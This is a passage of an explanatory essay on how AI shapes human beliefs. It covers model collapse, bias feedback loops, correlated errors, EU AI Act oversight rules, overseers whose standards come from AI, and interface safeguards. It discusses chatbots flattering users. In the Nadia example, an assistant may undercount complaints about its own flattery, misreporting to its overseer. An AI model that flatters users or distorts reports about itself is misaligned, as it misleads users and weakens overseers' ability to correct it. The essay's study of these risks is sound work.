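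| Learns only from the first model's answers and copies them faithfully | 78% | 20% | 2% |

The last row shows no further loss, so the squaring causes the loss and the loop only carries it forward. Faithful copying can still lose a view, because a view with a 2% share has a 13% chance of being absent from 100 randomly picked texts, and a model can't learn a view that is missing from its training text. Fresh human text matters most in later rounds. Without it, fewer than one answer in a million would give the third view after one more round. If people's original views supply half the text in every round, the shares settle at about 95%, 5% and 0.4%. The third view survives, but the majority view dominates the AI's answers almost as much as before.

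"Model collapse" is the loss of quality and variety in models trained on other models' output. Castro and colleagues cite work that found no collapse when synthetic text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it. The original text is still available, so the first row of the table is close to a worst case. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that even when a company filters AI-written text out of its training data and pays people to write more, the new text will carry the old model's slant if its writers have already taken their views from chatbots. In the calculation, the half that comes from people would then also drift towards 78%, 20% and 2%.

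### A spiral without any error

Castro, Gao and Martin built a mathematical model in which what people produce narrows even though the AI makes no mistakes. Each user has a preference, such as how far to the right she wants a news article to lean, and preferences follow a bell curve. The AI knows the curve but not her place on it. She can describe what she wants, and the more precisely she does so, the more effort it takes. The article she gets is

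output = w × what she conveyed + (1 − w) × the average preference,

where w is between 0 and 1 and rises with the precision of her message. If w is 0.5, a journalist who wants an article two steps to the right of the average will typically get one that is one step to the right. She can put in more effort to raise w, or write the article herself at a fixed cost.

People with ordinary preferences accept the default because it is close enough. People with less common preferences explain to the AI what they want, and those with the most unusual preferences work without it. The users who end up furthest from what they wanted are those whose preferences are just ordinary enough that they accept the default. Although everyone behaves sensibly, the articles vary less than the journalists' preferences do. A slant can also spread unnoticed in the model. If the AI leans slightly to the right, slightly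 fewer than half of its users are better served and the rest are worse served, so overall satisfaction barely changes while the articles as a whole move to the right.

Castro and colleagues then let the next AI learn its curve from the articles. As the curve narrows, the AI pulls an unusual request harder towards the centre, and the user needs more effort to get the same result. If everybody has to use the AI and no preference lies beyond some fixed distance from the average, even the most unusual users eventually stop explaining themselves, and all the articles become identical after a finite number of rounds. If there is no such limit, some people always find it worth explaining themselves, so the articles never become identical in a finite number of rounds, though their variety may shrink towards zero.

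The result changes again if people can work without the AI. Variety then stays above a minimum, and in simulations it rises and falls in cycles. The most unusual users stop using the AI when it serves them too badly. Their own writing then enters the next training set, which makes the AI more useful to them for a while.

These are theorems and simulations about a simplified world in which each AI learns only from the latest round of work, users know exactly how the AI will respond, and people's preferences stay the same. The journalist still wants her article two steps to the right even when every published article sits at the centre. So in this model, the spiral makes people's writing alike while their preferences still differ. People would come to think alike only if they also learned from what they read.

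### How people pick up an AI's bias

People did learn in Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one task, the first 50 people saw sets of faces for half a second each and judged whether each set was more sad than happy. Half the sets were, but people called 53% of them sad. A neural network trained on these judgements classified 65% of new sets as sad.

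Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network, giving their own answer each time before they saw the network's. They called 51% of the sets sad in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. Because they answered first, they can't have been copying the network's answer to each set, and had learned to see faces as sadder. When other people took the network's place, the bias did not grow.

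The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements it learned from were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot also trained it on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards "sad", and it reproduced the tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every set as sad. If the faces don't help predict the label, the network is most accurate when it always gives the more common answer. A language model behaves similarly at a temperature of zero.

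They found a similar effect with a commercial product. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants had to choose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure hardly changed.

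This is the most direct evidence that a group can pick up a bias from a machine that learned it from other people. But the researchers ran the loop only once. They didn't train a second network on the more biased judgements or test whether the bias lasted. The loop can also spread accurate judgements. When the task was to estimate how many dots were moving to the right, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

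### Knowledge that drops out of use

Knowledge collapse happens when people rely on sources that repeat the most common knowledge, so that less common knowledge gradually drops out of circulation even if nothing is deleted. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that because a chatbot is easier to reach than a library, people become less likely to meet ideas outside the range it offers. The view that the Seattle strikers should have taken over the city, for example, would still be in the archives, but hardly anyone would know to look for it.

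Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from the study of social learning, suggests how this could leave everyone worse off. People can find things out for themselves, which takes effort, or copy others, which takes less. Copying is advantageous while few people do it. As copiers multiply, more of them copy from other copiers whose information is out of date, until copying has no advantage over finding things out. At that point the population is no better off than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where models copy from people and from other models. It also describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which a generative AI becomes less useful as more people rely on it, and society can end up worse off than before AI existed.

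Both of these are theoretical, and there is only indirect evidence that people have stopped contributing. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) cites a study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Activity there fell by 16% in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. Some of the missing questions had probably been answered many times before, so losing them would do no harm. But later models learn from public answers to new questions, and other programmers can't read a private conversation with a chatbot.

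Using several different models might slow the loss, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues, but only if the models really differ. Wright and colleagues found that newer models in most families made a wider range of claims than older ones, which is another reason not to treat the collapse as inevitable.

### When people make the same mistakes

Suppose that three sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and that someone goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, she is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

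0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

So she is right 89.6% of the time. If the three sources always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and asking two more sources gains her nothing.

With identical sources, she also loses the warning that disagreement gives. Independent sources all agree on 52% of the questions, and when they do, they are right more than 98% of the time. On the rest, one of them disagrees with the others, so she knows to look further. Identical sources always agree, even on the one question in five that they get wrong. Premise 1 of the argument from hidden training requires noticing reasons for distrust, and disagreement between sources is one of the easiest ways to notice them.

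A partial overlap can be as bad as a complete one. If two of the three sources are chatbots with identical errors and the third is a historian, the chatbots outvote her whenever she disagrees, so the majority is again right 80% of the time. Someone counting votes would do better to treat the two chatbots as one source.

Independence isn't always worth having. If three independent sources are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right just 35% of the time, because each source is wrong more often than it is right. If everybody relied instead on a single source that was right 90% of the time, they would be right more often than the majority was, with less work. A society that converges on a much better source will usually hold more true beliefs.

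Institutions that rely on the same source also make the same mistakes at the same time. If 1,000 hospitals depend on independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, about 200 of them get any given question wrong, and the other 800 can show them the error. If all 1,000 use the same source, they all get the same one question in five wrong. Economists call a related problem algorithmic monoculture. As Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno explain, a shared algorithm can make each decision-maker more accurate and still leave society worse off. For example, an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but will probably be rejected again if both use the same software.

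Sourati and colleagues go further and say that groups whose members reason differently consistently outperform groups of the ablest individuals. But the paper they cite uses a mathematical model of problem-solving to show that such groups can do better, which doesn't establish that they generally do.

The arithmetic doesn't apply to questions that have no right answer. If nearly everyone came to think that the Seattle strike was justified, no error rate would rise. The loss would be that people knew the subject less well. In a passage that Sourati and colleagues quote, John Stuart Mill wrote that people come to know a subject by hearing every variety of opinion about it. Someone who has never heard the view that the strikers should have gone further hasn't rejected it, and can't say why she doesn't hold it. If people had heard all three views and still agreed, their agreement would not threaten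 their autonomy.

### The case for agreement

People can also differ too much. They need some shared facts to argue about the same thing. A standard language helps them work together and can protect speakers of unfashionable dialects from prejudice. Sourati and colleagues accept these points, which opponents of uniformity often leave out.

Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, argues that AI could repair some of the damage done by social media. He calls social media a diverging technology because it shows each user a different version of events. Language models start from much the same answer for everyone, so he calls them a converging technology. His example is a dispute on X about an immigration agent who shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. When users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, it answered that she had not, which displeased many of the conservatives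 who had asked. Other companies' models gave similar answers.

An answer that people can't dismiss as the other side's propaganda would be valuable in such a dispute. Matthews offers no measurements, but some experiments are consistent with the argument. GPT-4.1 moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the economists' view, and AI summaries of news articles were less partisan than the articles themselves. But partisans were harder to persuade after reading that the model was biased against them. If people come to associate each chatbot with one party, they may choose their own party's, as they do with television channels.

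Grok also told users that the agent had not been justified in using lethal force. That is partly a question of law and values, and agreement among chatbots does less to settle such a question than to settle what a video shows. Matthews recognises this difficulty in his own precedent, American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts. Americans shared a picture of events, but it had narrow limits. In 1961, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. Someone who watched all three networks would have had little chance of noticing the limits they shared.

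Ghafouri makes a different case for uniformity. If AI puts the knowledge of every field into similar plain language, ideas within each field may become more alike, but people can combine ideas from different fields more easily. An economist might learn more from a clear summary of ecology than from a journal full of unfamiliar terms. This theory has not yet been tested. Ghafouri also says the benefit depends on users questioning and recombining what they get, which people who followed wrong advice on four puzzles out of five were not doing.

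### What the outcome depends on

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno name six measurable conditions that affect convergence, which they don't regard as inevitable. The last two rows of the table come from the work on feedback loops.

| Condition | People converge more if |
|---|---|
| Concentration of providers | A few companies serve most users |
| Similarity of models | Different companies' models give the same answers |
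| Personalisation | Everyone gets the same default answer |
| Prompts and context | People ask in similar ways and add little about themselves |
| Uptake | People adopt answers without comparing them with anything |
| Link to action | People act on the advice |
| Working without AI | People with unusual views can't afford to do so |
| Training text | Little of it comes from people whom AI hasn't influenced |

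These conditions interact. Breaking up a dominant company would do little if its successors trained similar models, because five chatbots that make the same errors are effectively one source. The similarity would matter less if people habitually compared the models' answers with a book or a friend's opinion.

Personalisation is the hardest to judge. In Castro and colleagues' model, people's work stays more varied when it is easier for them to tell the AI what they want. *Narrowing the Horizon* warns that personalised systems can confine people to echo chambers even narrower than the standard answer. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) similarly say that feedback loops between people and AI are already making ideas more uniform and may also lead to fragmentation.

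A chatbot can push people apart on one question while bringing them together on another. Suppose that Maya asks the same chatbot about the cancelled dinner. She explains that her mother is ill, and it replies that she did nothing wrong and deserves friends who understand. She and Ruth now disagree about the dinner more than they did before. They may also have come to agree, without discussing it, that a friend is someone to assess and, if necessary, drop.

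## Human oversight when the overseers' beliefs also come from AI

Suppose the company behind the chatbot asks Ruth and Maya to rate the chatbot's advice. Both rate it highly because it agreed with their own beliefs about friendship. The company may conclude that the advice is good and train its next model to give more of it. But if those beliefs came partly from the chatbot, the ratings are weaker evidence than they appear.

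An overseer may have every power she needs to check and correct an AI system and still misjudge it if her idea of good performance came from that system. This can happen wherever the people who check AI systems also use AI to form their views.

### Four levels of oversight

People oversee AI as users, professionals, developers or auditors, and citizens. In each role, they need to know something they didn't learn from the system.

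| Level | What the overseer decides | What she must know independently of the system |
|---|---|---|
| A user checking an answer | Whether to believe it | Something to compare it with, such as another history of the Seattle strike |
| A professional supervising a system | Whether to follow its recommendation | Enough about the field to recognise a bad recommendation, and where the system tends to fail |
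| A developer or auditor testing a model | Whether to release or change it | The right answers to the test questions, or a reasoned view of what a good answer would be |
| A public setting the rules | What companies may build and sell | How AI is affecting people, and what people want from it |

Oversight at one level can make up for weakness at another. A user who can't judge an account of the strike is safer if an auditor has tested the model on labour history. This works less well if the auditor's idea of a balanced history comes from the same model.

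Organisations typically assign oversight either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to people trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). A pharmacist who uses an AI system to check for drug interactions is a domain expert. She knows many dangerous combinations but may not know that the system is weak on newly approved drugs.

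She may also have less control than her job description suggests. If the system flags 5 of the day's 300 prescriptions, she will probably think hard about those 5 and approve the other 295 with little thought, although she is responsible for all of them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes this as a redistribution of attention, confidence and responsibility that shapes a person's judgement even when she makes the final decision. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that an overseer needs the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest what the system proposes, without which her approval is a formality.

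*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers two tests for whether people really control a system. A system passes the "tracking" test if its behaviour responds to people's reasons, and the "tracing" test if someone can trace its behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. A ration shop that used Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, failed both tests when it denied someone food. The system didn't respond to the country's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

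### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that Article 14 may be the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

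The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed areas such as education, employment, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that it would include 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it about history or politics, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that a design likely to encourage automation bias doesn't make a system high-risk either. Someone who uses a chatbot at home isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

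So Article 14 doesn't help the woman who asks about Seattle. She benefits from the Act's duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI, one of the transparency rules listed in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). But a banner saying only that had no measurable effect in the experiment on flattering chatbots. Extending Article 14 to her conversation would be hard because it relies on an organisation to appoint and train an overseer, and at home the only possible overseer is the user.

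These duties don't apply yet, even for high-risk systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

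The Omnibus also weakened a duty on all providers and deployers, not just those with high-risk systems. Instead of ensuring that their staff are AI-literate, they now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Smaller firms had found the old duty costly, and little is lost if it led only to a perfunctory annual training. But the people who will oversee high-risk systems in 2027 are often already using AI at work, and their employers now have a weaker obligation to prepare them.

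### Whether the law can require or test awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the awareness rule will achieve much as it stands. A provider might treat it as a duty to notify and add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight. But the causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, poor training and a lack of accountability, and the provider controls few of these. The deployer controls many more, yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. They argue that the deployer's duties should cover it by implication, though a court might not accept this.

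Someone would then have to prove that an overseer lacked awareness. Courts do establish mental states, such as intent in criminal trials. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that an overseer's automation bias could be evidence that the company had failed to make her aware of it. The experiments on warnings cast doubt on that inference, because an AI often kept influencing people who knew about its bias. An overseer could likewise be well aware of automation bias and still show it, so a company might comply fully with the rule and still get biased oversight.

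The law could instead require companies to reduce the bias itself, an option Laux and Ruschemeier discuss. That would address the problem directly, but a court would still have to detect the bias. A single wrong decision rarely proves it, recreating the work in an experiment would be slow and expensive, and no standard test exists. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the records for signs of inattention. For example, if an overseer approved 40 recommendations in two minutes, an expert could reasonably say that three seconds each was not enough.

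To call a decision biased, a court also needs some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, an AI system selects job applicants for interview, and its provider treats the selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The overseer may still reasonably think it fair, because with such small numbers one more woman would have made the rates equal. If she approves the list, she may be deferring to the machine or exercising good judgement. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter, and its standard may differ from the provider's definition of fairness.

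A rule that punishes only excessive trust can also make people more likely to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may deliberately accept some human error so that humans keep making the decisions. But some of those errors would harm the people affected by the decisions, such as a patient whose pharmacist overrules a correct warning.

### The circularity argument

Even a perfectly alert overseer needs something to judge the system by. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, a working paper for a conference at Trinity College in Connecticut, raises this problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Alignment assumes that people get their values at least partly from somewhere other than AI. If AI systems substantially shape those values, Wihbey argues, the result is "AI aligning with itself". The argument can be adapted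 to oversight in three steps:

1. Oversight needs a standard that the system did not supply.
2. People increasingly form their standards with the help of AI.
3. So when people approve of an AI system, their approval may reflect its own influence on them.

The first premise is too strict if any influence from the system disqualifies a standard. Students often judge a teacher by standards they learned from her, and a student she taught to check sources can use that lesson to catch her mistakes. The forum post *AI models inherently alter human values* imagines Gail, who likes archery, ukulele covers and crafts before she starts watching YouTube. On the strict reading, an ideally aligned system would recommend videos that suit those interests and disregard any new ones its recommendations had created. But Gail might be glad to have discovered pottery, and a system that ignored this would serve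 her badly. A better premise is that oversight needs a standard the system could fail to meet, wherever that standard came from.

The second premise is clearly true if it means that people consult AI about what is good, fair or accurate. It is less clear how much this changes their standards. The closest evidence is the experiment in which people worked alongside a neural network and learned to see faces as sadder. By the end, the network's answers would have looked more accurate to them than at the start, although the network hadn't improved. But this was a laboratory task, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say there is too little evidence to tell how widely people hand their judgement to AI in daily life. They also doubt that a human baseline free of AI's influence still exists, which would make the premise harder to test over time.

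The possibility that approval may reflect the system's influence matters because approval is informative only to the extent that people give it more often to good systems than to bad ones. Suppose that half of all systems are good, and that people approve of 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An approved system then has a 75% chance of being good. If the bad systems influence their users until 80% of them are approved too, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% an overseer would assume without knowing whether people approved.

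The tracking test wouldn't reveal the problem, because a system that has taught people what to want will appear to respond very well to their reasons.

### An analyst and her complaints

Nadia works for a company that makes an AI assistant, and she has to handle 1,000 complaints about it. Of these, 600 are about it being slow, 300 are about factual mistakes, and 100 are about it telling users what they wanted to hear. She asks the assistant to sort and summarise the complaints.

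If the assistant overlooks a fifth of the complaints at random, the summary will contain about 480, 240 and 80 of the three kinds. The totals are wrong, but flattery still makes up 10% of the problem, so Nadia's priorities won't change. Now suppose it overlooks 5% of the complaints about speed and mistakes but 80% of those about flattery. The summary would then contain 570, 285 and 20, and flattery would seem to be about 2% of the problem. This can happen without the assistant deliberately protecting itself, because the flaw that people complained about also makes the complaints hard for it to recognise. A model that learned to value agreement can mistake "It was so supportive of my business plan" for praise.

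Nadia's assistant may have sorted every complaint correctly, but she can't tell from the summary. She can check by reading 50 complaints picked at random. About five should concern flattery, and the chance of finding none is less than 1%. Anthropic's researchers made a similar check when they compared some of Claude's ratings of Claude conversations with human ratings. Nadia doesn't need to be fully independent of the assistant here, because an hour of reading can expose an error in its summary of 1,000 complaints.

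But reading the complaints protects Nadia only from bad evidence. Suppose she has used the assistant every day for a year and has come to regard agreement as ordinary politeness. She reads the five complaints, decides these customers were in a bad mood, and files them under "other". This is the case the circularity argument describes, because her standard now needs checking. A colleague who rarely uses the assistant might disagree with her. The customers have also supplied a different standard by complaining about something Nadia thinks is fine.

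Nadia's 1,000 complaints would not include any from satisfied users who had adopted false beliefs, like those in Anthropic's study. To find these users, the company would have to check what its users came to believe against the facts.

### Checking against the world, and with AI

Overseers can check many claims against evidence that doesn't come from the AI, which limits how far the AI can shape the beliefs used to oversee it. If a pharmacist's AI system calls a dangerous drug combination safe, patients may fall ill even if she believes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The researchers could detect this only because they knew the right diagnoses independently of both the AI and the doctors.

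Such feedback can come too late for the patient, and some questions never get any. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that only another legal procedure can assess whether a court's judgement was correct. No test will settle whether the Seattle strike was justified or whether Maya is a good friend, though facts still bear on both questions. Ruth's opinion of Maya might change, for example, if she remembered that Maya's mother was ill. The circularity argument is strongest for questions that remain open once people agree on the facts, and Wihbey's concern about values applies to the same questions.

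AI can also help people find errors. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that AI could serve as an "epistemic backstop," for example by flagging fallacies in political speeches or checking a financial adviser's recommendations for conflicts of interest. Nadia could ask another company's model to look for complaints that her assistant had misfiled. This needn't be circular, because she can read the flagged complaints herself instead of accepting the second model's verdict, and checking 30 of them is much faster than reading 1,000.

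This works better for false alarms than for omissions. Nadia will notice a complaint that the second model wrongly flagged when she reads it, but nothing will alert her to one that it and her assistant both missed for the same reason. Models from different companies often give similar answers, so the second search may add less than she hopes. She should still read some complaints that neither model flagged.

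Independent checks are hardest to arrange when the public sets the rules, because legislators need to know what people want and may use AI to find out. Wihbey discusses attempts to replace some opinion polling with simulated respondents, which some researchers call "silicon sampling". A government that used it to decide how to regulate AI would be using a model to estimate what people think of models. Officials who invite comments from real people may have a different problem. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* gives the example of an agency that receives a million coherent submissions, all within the rules, which is more than it can process. The agency would be tempted to have an AI summarise them, and would then be in Nadia's position with far more material.

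### When AI agents inform other agents

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, so a person is less likely to read what they produce than what other AI systems produce. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* predicts that some agents will work as researchers, journalists and archivists, gathering information and passing it to people or to other agents. It cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

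Wihbey imagines a region that has lost its newspapers. Entrepreneurs start an outlet in which an agent, trained on every earlier story about the area, collects records of public meetings and police activity. It also emails people for comment. The few human employees check only stories about people such as the governor or a mayor. The coverage is dull but fairly accurate, and the region had no real news before. But residents start to act on what the agent treats as important, and the agent then reports on what they do, so it becomes harder to tell which concerns are the residents' own.

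Wihbey anticipates the objection that human journalists are also biased and predictable, but considers it beside the point. The objection is more relevant than he allows, because readers have always judged newspapers partly by standards they learned from newspapers. They could tell when a paper was wrong because there were rival papers and some readers had been at the events it described. The imagined region has no rival outlet, but a resident can still go to a council meeting and compare what happened with the story.

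Chains of agents make such comparisons harder. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* gives the example of an agent that is writing a report on market sentiment and picks up a fictional social media story about a company's collapse. Other AI systems then repeat the report. An investor who later finds five accounts of the company's troubles may think they confirm one another, although all five come from the same fictional story. Hardwig said that somebody at the end of a chain of trust must have the evidence, but nobody in this chain does. If enough investors sell their shares, the story may partly come true.

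Caveats can also disappear as AI agents pass claims to one another. If each agent had a hypothetical 90% chance of passing on the warning that a claim is unconfirmed, the warning would have a 59% chance of surviving five handovers. The person at the end of the chain can't tell whether a confident sentence began as a guess.

People can't solve this by approving everything an agent does. Checking 2,000 steps at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. People would approve a system, monitor it while it runs, and make individual decisions only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it relies on someone judging the stakes correctly beforehand. For example, a false claim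 about a company in a research note may seem low-stakes, but another agent could later trade on it.

Careless approval can also make later systems harder to oversee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how a tired overseer may approve any plan whose explanation reads fluently. If the developer counts her approval as a success and trains on it, the next version may produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easier to skim, and she will check them even less carefully. This mechanism is much like the one that produces sycophancy, but the paper presents the loop only as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

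An agent could make its conclusions easier to check by giving its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence and the conditions under which each conclusion would fail. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes such an audit trail, but warns that when current models explain their reasoning, they can give a plausible story for an answer they had already reached. A log of the documents an agent opened is more dependable. With logs from every agent in the chain, the investor could have traced all five accounts to one post without trusting any agent's explanation.

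## Safeguards against over-reliance and uniformity

Most safeguards depend on somebody's effort. A log of an AI agent's sources, for example, helps an investor only if she opens it. Users can think before they ask an AI, designers can build interfaces that make users think, developers can train and test models differently, and governments can restrict some products and pay for alternatives. These measures try to change what people do or what the AI gives them, because warnings left most of an AI's influence in place.

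### What users can do

AI literacy teaching explains what AI systems do and where they fail, so that people can judge when to rely on them. Ibrahim and colleagues propose using it to correct specific misconceptions. For example, people struggle to predict whether a chatbot that succeeds at one task will succeed at another. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest plain summaries of test results, since few people know what a score of 85% on MMLU, a standard test of models' knowledge, means for them.

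They report no trial in which such teaching reduced over-reliance, so this proposal is untested. The nearest evidence is Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, where payment and feedback made people reject wrong advice more often. Pupils might therefore learn more from catching a chatbot's mistakes than from a lecture about them. A history class could ask a chatbot about a local event the pupils have already studied, then mark its answer. The lesson would take an hour, but it would soon be out of date because next year's model will make different mistakes.

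People can also write down their own answer before they ask, as the autocomplete researcher Mor Naaman does. When the answer is a number, they can then measure how far the AI moved them. Researchers call this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a woman guesses that 40,000 workers joined the Seattle strike, a chatbot tells her 65,000, and she settles on 60,000. She has moved 20,000 of the 25,000 between her guess and the chatbot's answer, so she gave that answer a weight of 0.8. That is reasonable for a guess, but it would be alarming for an opinion she had thought about for years. Her view on whether the strike was justified can't be measured this way, but if she wrote it down in a sentence before asking the chatbot, she could still see which way it had moved.

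Even when people have a first answer to record, recording it before they see the AI's may protect them only against copying. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, participants always gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they still learned to see faces as sadder.

### Interfaces that make people think

Few people will write down an answer unless they have to, so cognitive forcing builds a step into the software that makes users think before they can accept the AI's output. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt experts who might otherwise act on a first impression.

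*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs for reducing over-reliance on AI in a study of 199 people. One design made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also helped more with people who enjoy effortful thinking, who are already less likely to over-rely on AI.

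Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea with 214 people on writing tasks based on long documents, such as a set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each task. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third answered both sets. A control group went straight to the draft.

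The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Combining them with the what-if questions seemed to bring no benefit and may have done harm. Yet users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so designers can't rely on users' preferences to choose between them. Each group had only about 53 people, and a single session can't show whether people would still answer the questions carefully after many drafts.

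Making people more sceptical also makes them less accurate when the AI is right. Suppose that people using an ordinary interface accept 95% of an AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, while people who must answer questions first accept 90% and 50%. For simplicity, assume that anyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one, and anyone who rejects a right answer ends up wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the questions raise people's accuracy from 72.5% to 78%. If it is right 95% of the time, the questions lower their accuracy from about 91% to 88%. People are equally accurate with either interface when the AI is right about 86% of the time.

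Those acceptance rates are invented, but they show why a delay that helps with a poor system can be a nuisance with a good one. But Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable system's remaining errors are more convincing and so harder to catch. Forced thinking therefore makes the most sense for questions that AI systems often get wrong and for decisions that people can't undo.

### Doubt, sources and contradictions

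An interface can also help people decide whether to accept an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots in real conversations, cites two experiments on this by Sunnie Kim and her colleagues. In one, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

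Ibrahim and colleagues point out that human raters often prefer confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Post-training on those ratings may therefore remove expressions of uncertainty that help reduce over-reliance. The researchers suggest changing the training rewards to penalise unwarranted certainty, but they don't test this.

In the other experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and her colleagues had 308 people answer questions that had objective answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included links to sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

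A company could have its model answer the same question several times and show users where the answers differ. This would take more computing power, but it would catch errors that vary between answers, such as an invented date. It wouldn't catch a consistent slant, such as favouring the strikers in every account of a strike, because the answers would all agree.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when checking them is easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. People over-relied on the AI less when its explanation was easy to check. An argument about the strike takes much longer to check than a suggested path through a maze, which anyone can trace in seconds, and a link to a 400-page history doesn't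 help a reader who has ten minutes.

### Several views in one answer

The measures described so far help people reject bad answers, but they do little when a chatbot gives millions of people the same decent answer. Shur-Ofry (2023) argues in *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* that transparency and explainability can't solve this problem because they don't widen the range of what people see. Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers to questions with many possible answers were highly concentrated compared with people's. Shur-Ofry proposes the principle of multiplicity, under which developers would design systems to expose users to a wider range of narratives and alternatives.

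Developers have some methods for reducing uniformity, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several of them. "Overton" training rewards a model for covering the range of reasonable views in one answer. In "modular pluralism", a large model uses output from smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community.

Both approaches assume that a model can represent disagreement accurately. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a study by Shi and Haupt in which models simulated the positions of 277 professional philosophers and produced an artificial consensus on matters where the philosophers disagree. If a model does this to philosophers, who publish their disagreements, its summary of opinion about the Seattle strike may also make the sides sound closer than they are. Answers that present several views also take longer to read.

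### Giving the AI a different role

People find it hard to stay attentive when their job is to correct an AI that is usually right. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their report than when they wrote it themselves. They recommend giving people and AI systems separate tasks where possible, so that people keep using their skills.

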